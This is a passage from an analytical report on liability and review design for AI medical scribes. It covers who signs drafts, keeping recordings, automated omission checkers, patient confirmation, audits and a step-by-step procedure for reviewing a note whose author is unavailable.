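The threat of a lawsuit does little to counter this. A doctor whose pay depends on the number of patients seen loses money straight away by reading slowly. Unutzer points out that a missed error leads to a successful claim only if it is serious, makes the note fall below the accepted standard and injures the patient. That is unlikely for any one note, although the risk adds up over thousands. Even when negligence injures someone, it seldom leads to a claim, according to NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from an insurer's website.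 So a hospital can't safely assume that signers will read carefully just because they are liable.

Two comments show what being present and having a recording each add. One clinician had seen a woman after an orthopaedic admission, along with her husband, who had recently had bleeding in his gut. The scribe attributed both problems to the wife. The note "all sounded reasonable", and only someone who knew which of them had bled would have had reason to doubt it. In the other case, a scribe recorded the doctor as giving the odds of a cure, when the patient had guessed them. The doctor discovered the error from the recording or transcript, which an absent colleague could also have checked.

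Atiku and Olakotan go too far when they conclude that working conditions make human oversight impossible. They interpreted how people discuss the problem and did not count how many hold each view. Some commenters insisted on always proofreading, and several said that scribes had not led them to see more patients. Most commenters were also talking about their own consultations. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a similar study of online discussions published in August 2026, found worries about legal responsibility but no independently verified harm to patients or confirmed legal outcomes.

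### How signer, hospital and vendor may share liability

No US federal statute divides responsibility between doctors and AI systems, according to AJMC (2026), so courts would have to apply general negligence and product liability law. Sara Gerke, a legal scholar who studies medical AI, told Physicians Practice (2026) that liability now "likely mainly falls on physicians and also hospitals". Her prediction draws partly on focus groups with surgeons.

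A hospital can itself be liable if it fails to vet and govern AI tools properly, which includes validating them, training staff and auditing results (Medical Economics, 2025). It may also decide who signs, how many drafts each person gets and how long it keeps the recordings. An absent signer has little influence over any of these, so a patient's lawyer would have good reason to sue the hospital as well.

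Vendors are further from the patient. Gerke and colleagues (2025) note in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* that current AI transcription tools are not regulated medical devices in the US, which leaves others to ensure that they are safe. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that 27 AI scribes were in use in England and that none was regulated as a medical device. Vendors of unregulated tools can still be sued, but no device regulator has checked their products beforehand.

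Suppose a doctor who was not at the consultation signs a draft that doubles the dose of a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds. The hospital has deleted the recording. The table uses general principles to show how the blame might be argued, but no court has tested these arguments.

| Party | What the patient could allege | What the party could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Absent signer | Approved a dose without confirming it | The dose was plausible, and there was no recording to check |
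| Doctor who saw the patient | Left the check to someone who could not know the right dose | Stated the correct dose aloud and never saw the draft |
| Hospital | Gave the draft to the wrong person and deleted the evidence | Its policy told signers to ask the treating doctor when in doubt |
| Vendor | Knew that the product got doses wrong and gave no warning | The contract required a clinician to check every draft |

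The vendor's reply is realistic. A lawyer told Medical Economics (2026) in February that many contracts require a physician to sign off and contain broad disclaimers, though a vendor might still be liable if its product were wholly deficient. The NSO slides list as an open question whether developers owe patients any duty when a human checks the output. A signature may therefore protect the vendor even if the signer had no way to find the error.

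The insurer The Doctors Company lists separate responsibilities for clinicians and the organisations they work for in its *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians*, and states that its guidelines are not rules. Brady reports that a Texas insurer warns doctors against rubber-stamping AI notes. MDA National holds the clinician who conducted the consultation responsible, which suggests that the treating doctor in the blood thinner case could not rely on a colleague's signature.

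The lawsuits that have become public are about privacy. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* describes patients' claims that three Californian health systems, Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, recorded them without consent. All three used the same scribe, Abridge. Because these cases concern consent, they are unlikely to settle who is accountable for a wrong dose.

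Hospitals can shift some of the cost by contract. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) recommend negotiating licences carefully, for example over indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. A hospital that wants absent clinicians to sign should first check whether the vendor's indemnity applies only when the treating clinician has reviewed the draft. If it does, a colleague's signature could leave the hospital without cover. These contracts are usually confidential, so the colleague is unlikely to know the terms.

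## How should review and sign-off be designed?

The clinician who was at the consultation should check the draft first, preferably before seeing the next patient. Anyone who reviews it later needs the source record, enough time to use it and a way to refuse to sign. Their signature should show what they checked. Researchers have tested a few of these measures, mostly in small studies. The others are based on reasoning about what each reviewer can know.

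### Who signs first, and what the signature states

A signed note usually drops off the list of unfinished work, so if a colleague signs first, the treating clinician may never look at the draft. A later reviewer can restore only some of what is missing. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) used an AI model to determine why facts were missing from AI drafts of 3,000 US primary care visits. The drafting software had left out a fact that was in the transcript in only 14.9% of cases. Other causes included reasoning that nobody voiced, medical terms the doctor put into everyday words, and speech recognition errors.

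A reviewer with the transcript could probably also work out some of the garbled or reworded facts. The team also compared the drafts with notes based on patients' health records, which may contain things that nobody established at the visit. Even so, the treating clinician is the obvious person to ask about reasoning that wasn't said aloud. US hospitals already run programmes that send doctors queries about gaps in their notes, and the paper proposes automating them. The treating doctor can answer "Did you examine the abdomen?" in seconds on the same day, while a colleague would have to guess.

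An ordinary signature does not show which kind of check took place. A hospital could replace it with separate statements, and let each signer make only those that are true:

- I took part in this consultation.
- I compared this note with the full recording.
- I accept responsibility for the treatment plan.

A supervisor who listened to the recording at home could make the second and third statements. The treating doctor could make the first and third without replaying the recording. If nobody from the consultation has confirmed a new dose, the GP can see that and knows to telephone before prescribing it.

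Separate statements help the reader of the note, but they may not make the signer more careful, because ticking a box can become as automatic as signing. The hospital should therefore leave the boxes empty by default, stop the AI from filling them in, and log how much of the recording each signer played. The log would not prove that a signer listened, but it would show if someone who claimed to have checked the recording of a 15-minute consultation had played only 12 seconds of it.

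The software also has to keep unreviewed text separate from the record. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Ontario's privacy commissioner wants AI scribes to mark text that nobody has reviewed and to block its disclosure until someone has. Manitoba's health authority tells clinicians to label AI-generated notes with the scribe's name. US hospitals cannot let practitioners sign entries they cannot see, so the sign button should also stay inactive until the whole draft is available on screen.

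A blocked note might contain an urgent dose change that a GP is waiting for, so the hospital needs a way to send one confirmed fact while the rest of the draft stays blocked.

### Links from each sentence to its source

Some review screens let a clinician click a sentence in the draft to see the passage it came from. In a usability test reported in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians found this intuitive and thought it would fit into a busy day. The test does not show that they caught more errors.

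The evidence on whether links speed up review is mixed. A pilot study, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, gave doctors linked summaries of heart failure patients' records. Those who relied on the summaries reviewed charts more efficiently and no less accurately. But in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports with the relevant data beside each section, and the review took as long as before. They found information more easily but still had to check the whole report because they were responsible for it. Sign-off is closer to the second task, so a hospital should not count on links to save much time.

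A link can also give false reassurance. *VERGE* (2026) tested a system that searches clinical notes for symptoms of bowel cancer in younger adults and then checks its own findings. The most common error it caught was a genuine quotation attached to the wrong finding. The scribe that recorded a man's bleeding as his wife's could have produced a link like this. The link would have opened a real sentence about bleeding, and a hurried reviewer might not have noticed whose bleeding it was. Reviewers need to see enough of the surrounding conversation to tell who was speaking and whether anyone changed their mind later.

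Links from the draft to the transcript don't help reviewers find omissions, because an omitted detail has no sentence to click. The screen would also have to highlight the parts of the transcript that the draft did not use. Most of these would be greetings and small talk, so the software would need to pick out the ones that matter. The g-AMIE review screen showed the full transcript beside the draft, so reviewers could at least see the unused parts.

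### How long to keep the recording

Many organisations delete the source record soon after the consultation. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for information governance staff, says an organisation could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that NHS Scotland expects automatic deletion unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep the data, and that Manitoba tells clinics to set retention to 30 days. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps recordings and transcripts for 14 days and that Microsoft stores them for up to 90 days.

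IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog account of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says most US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly because they fear patients' lawyers could use them. Many never receive the audio from the scribe company. In Canada, most of the colleges that regulate doctors do not say whether clinicians must keep recordings, according to CMPA, which defends doctors against legal claims.

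These rules can work when the treating clinician checks the draft that day, but they can leave a clinician who was not at the consultation with no recording to check the draft against. Suppose a hospital deletes recordings after 14 days, and the treating doctor goes on three weeks' leave without reviewing a draft. A colleague who opens it on day 10 can replay the conversation. By day 15, the colleague has only the draft and the chart, and can no longer check whether the patient mentioned chest pain.

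Deleting at sign-off causes a different problem. If the colleague signs on day 2 and misses a wrong dose, the signature triggers the deletion. When the treating doctor comes back, she can check the note only against her three-week-old memory.

A better rule would start the countdown to deletion after the last planned review and leave the patient time to read the note and object. The hospital would also pause deletion while anyone disputed the note. Keeping recordings longer increases the privacy risk. Ontario's commissioner warns that it may be "virtually impossible to de-identify" a voice recording, so a leak could expose a patient even if the file had no name. The hospital can limit that risk by keeping the longer period for recordings whose drafts still await a check, restricting who can listen, and deleting the rest on its normal schedule.

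Some consultations will have no recording. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells clinicians to respect the wishes of a patient who still objects to the scribe after a discussion. The treating clinician then has to write the note, and a colleague who wasn't there cannot check it against a recording.

### Time to check and a way to refuse

Appointment schedules need to include time for clinicians to review drafts. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that few of the official documents on AI scribes specify how long a careful check should take or how a clinic should protect the time for it. A reviewer who was not at the consultation needs more time than the treating clinician. At about 150 words a minute, a 15-minute consultation produces a transcript of more than 2,000 words, which takes roughly nine minutes to read. Reading twenty such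 transcripts would take three hours, not counting corrections.

Atiku and colleagues argue that source links cannot make up for too little review time, and that an organisation should measure how much checking remains before it counts any savings from AI. Their evidence comes from online discussions, but the arithmetic supports them, because a hospital that allows two minutes per note has in effect decided that a reviewer who was not at the consultation will not read the transcript.

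When the treating clinician reviews the draft probably matters more than how long the review takes. A clinic could set aside two minutes at the end of each appointment for the clinician to add examination findings and check doses, and leave edits to the wording for later. The system could flag any draft that the treating clinician had not checked by the end of the day.

A reviewer must also be able to act on a doubt. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations in which UK clinicians tried different forms of AI decision support. In one form, the AI dealt with the patient separately and the clinician later had to approve or veto its decision. The clinicians and the actors playing patients all thought the clinician would be liable whatever happened, and both groups worried about disagreements between clinician and AI.

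A veto alone would not settle such a disagreement, because the patient still needs treatment. Besides "approve" and "reject", the review screen should therefore let the reviewer send the draft back to the treating clinician with a question, telephone the patient, arrange another appointment or pass the case to someone more senior. In discussions analysed by Atiku and colleagues, some contributors had no final say over a patient's discharge but thought the arrangement worked because they could escalate a concern. The hospital should count refusals as completed work. Otherwise, a doctor with a target of 30 notes a day has a reason to approve the doubtful ones.

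### Automated checks for errors

A second AI model can compare each draft with its transcript before a clinician opens it. This works fairly well for statements in the draft. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record judged the statements in summaries of hospital stays and agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of them.

Omissions are much harder to detect. To test AI judges, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for one error, which was an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202. They then had an AI model check the notes in eight ways, which differed in what the model looked for, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and how many times it answered.

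The model rated notes with an added or altered statement below the correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. In practice, a checker has no correct version to compare a note with, and under that condition none of the eight methods could usefully separate notes with an omission from complete ones. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not solve the problem. A model from another company did somewhat better on single notes but showed the same gap between the two kinds of error.

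Fox and colleagues argue that "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. They got better results when the software first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and graded how serious it would be to omit each one. It then searched the note for each fact and flagged the note if a critical one was missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes.

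A single long prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, and let it reason at greater length, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the method with separate steps, but it gave the reviewer only a score. The more expensive method named the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so the reviewer knew what to look for.

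The table applies the measured rates for these checks to 1,000 hypothetical hospital notes, of which 180 have an omission, the share that the UC Davis physicians reported. The results are illustrative and may not predict what a hospital would see, because the thresholds that Fox and colleagues set on their constructed notes did not carry over to 261 notes from real products.

| Method, and the notes on which the rates were measured | Notes with an omission caught | Notes with an omission missed | Sound notes flagged |
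|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, constructed notes | 44 | 136 | 22 |
| Single prompt, constructed notes | 66 | 114 | 51 |
| Separate steps, real notes, same threshold | 93 | 87 | 184 |
| Single prompt, real notes, same threshold | 153 | 27 | 362 |
| Single prompt, real notes, new threshold | 58 | 122 | 43 |

In the first row, two out of three flags are right, so a flag is worth following up. The absence of a flag is much less informative. Of the 934 notes without one, 136 (nearly 15%) still have an omission, compared with 18% of notes before the check. A reviewer who reads only the flagged notes would miss most of the omissions.

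The single prompt with its original threshold would flag more than half of the real notes, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore the flags. Some of those flags may be right, because the strict panel that cleared the notes probably passed over real omissions. A hospital still has to set the threshold on its own notes before relying on the tool.

Both methods almost always failed when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an allergy mentioned only in the plan. The method with separate steps was also weak at detecting invented content, so a hospital would need a second check for that. Neither method can detect the omission of a finding the doctor never mentioned aloud, such as a tender abdomen, and neither works once the transcript has been deleted.

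In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources, with and without software that flagged possible omissions. The share of omissions identified rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the software, but most of that increase seems to come from including the software's own flags in the count. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and their reading speed barely changed. All three were co-authors, and the study did not record which flags they accepted, so it is weak evidence that flags would improve signed notes.

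### Patients as checkers

Patients were at the consultation and know some things better than any doctor, so they can confirm their symptoms, the medicines they actually take, their allergies and what they agreed to do next. A doctor could read out a short summary before the patient leaves, much as g-AMIE asked patients to confirm their history at the end of the chat. If the scribe is still recording, the patient's corrections become part of the source record. In the chest pain consultation, where the answer about allergies was inaudible, one sentence about allergies in the summary would have given the patient a chance to repeat the answer.

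This may be especially useful for an AI-led intake like Akido's, where no other clinician has met the patient and the outreach worker could read the summary back. *Regulating the drafting fiction* lists patient confirmation among the checks that future guidance could specify. It is still unknown how many errors patients would catch this way.

Patients cannot check how a lump felt to the doctor or why the doctor ruled out a diagnosis. Someone who is in pain, confused or not fluent in the language may agree with whatever they hear. A patient may also not want a summary read aloud in front of a relative. A patient's confirmation should therefore count as extra evidence about what the patient said, and the clinician should remain responsible for the note.

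Patients can also correct a note after reading it online. This gives them longer to think, but a GP may already have acted on the error. According to the Oman Observer, patients can usually see their notes but not the recording or transcript, so they may be unable to prove that they never said something. A correction request should automatically pause deletion of the recording and transcript and go to the treating clinician.

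### Audits and monitoring

A hospital can find out what its reviewers miss by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the consultation recordings. It has to choose the sample at the time of the consultation, before the system deletes anything. The auditors should not know who signed each note, and they should agree beforehand on what counts as an error, since the choice of standard changed the error count so much in the Fox census.

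The sample has to be fairly large. If auditors find serious errors in five notes out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. A hospital should also draw a second, targeted sample from the places where errors cluster, such as allergies, medication and examinations recorded during telephone calls. It should report the results of that sample separately, because they will overstate the scribe's overall error rate.

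Auditors should report results separately for notes signed by clinicians who were at the consultation and those signed by clinicians who were not. This would show a hospital whether its own arrangement was letting more errors through, although it would not be a fair trial because absent clinicians may get the harder cases. For each serious error, auditors should then look at what happened next. They can check whether it carried over into later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it affected care, as Sorin and Klang want studies to do.

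Editing rates are easier to collect. As the UC Davis figures showed, they are a poor measure of how carefully any one doctor checks, but auditors can use a sudden fall in a doctor's edits to choose whose notes to compare with the recordings.

The cause may be a software update. Testers in south-west England, quoted in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, found that suppliers' accuracy was "not consistent over time" because the suppliers kept changing their algorithms. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three products they tested. A hospital should require a version number in its contract and repeat the audit after each major update.

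Updates can also make a scribe better. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, tested seven versions of a scribe called Hyperscribe. Its median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and most of the gain came when the team switched to newer AI models. For the test, clinicians spent a total of 919 hours writing scoring criteria for 823 cases.

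The same team collected 107 comments from clinicians using the scribe. One clinician reported that the scribe had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The team changed the instructions and the speech recognition software, and complaints of this kind fell. Over three months, comments about errors fell from 79% to 30% of the total. This suggests improvement, but it doesn't measure how often the scribe makes errors, because users may stop reporting faults they have got used to. Several members of the team work for the company that makes the scribe.

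### A model procedure when the author is unavailable

Take the doctor who changes a patient's dose of a blood thinner on Friday and then falls ill, leaving an unchecked draft. On Monday, the hospital could proceed as follows:

1. The records team pauses deletion of the recording and marks the draft "not confirmed by the treating clinician".
2. Someone asks whether the treating doctor is well enough for a short call. If she is, she confirms the dose and any examination findings, and the person who called her records what she said.
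3. If she is not, the hospital assigns the draft to a clinician who knows the specialty, has access to the recording and chart, and has time set aside for the review.
4. That reviewer deals with urgent matters first. He checks the new dose against the recording and the prescription, telephones the patient to ask what she is taking, and tells the GP what he has confirmed.
5. He listens to the recording and lists the important facts before he reads the draft. He then looks for each fact in the draft, and checks each statement in the draft against the recording.
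6. He corrects what the recording contradicts, and marks any statement that he cannot verify, such as an examination finding that nobody spoke aloud. He does not delete it, because it may be true.
7. If a doubt could affect treatment, he arranges for someone to see the patient.
8. He signs a statement of what he checked, or declines to sign and gives his reasons. If there is no recording, he leaves the draft unsigned and writes a separate note of what he has learned from the chart and the patient.
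9. When the treating doctor returns, she reviews the note and adds her own statement. The hospital then lets the normal deletion period begin.

The fifth step uses the method that helped Fox and colleagues' software. Nobody has tested whether it also helps people, but it should at least stop a fluent draft from shaping what the reviewer listens for.

The following is an example of the reviewer's statement. A hospital would need to check the wording against local law and its payers' rules.

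> I did not take part in this consultation. On 8 June I compared this AI-drafted note with the full audio recording and the patient's chart. I confirmed the current dose with the patient by telephone. I could not verify the examination findings marked in the text. The treating doctor has not yet reviewed this note.

The treating doctor could later add:

> I took part in this consultation on 5 June and reviewed this note on 22 June. I remember examining the patient's leg and confirm that finding. I do not remember whether we discussed her diet, and I have relied on the recording for that part.
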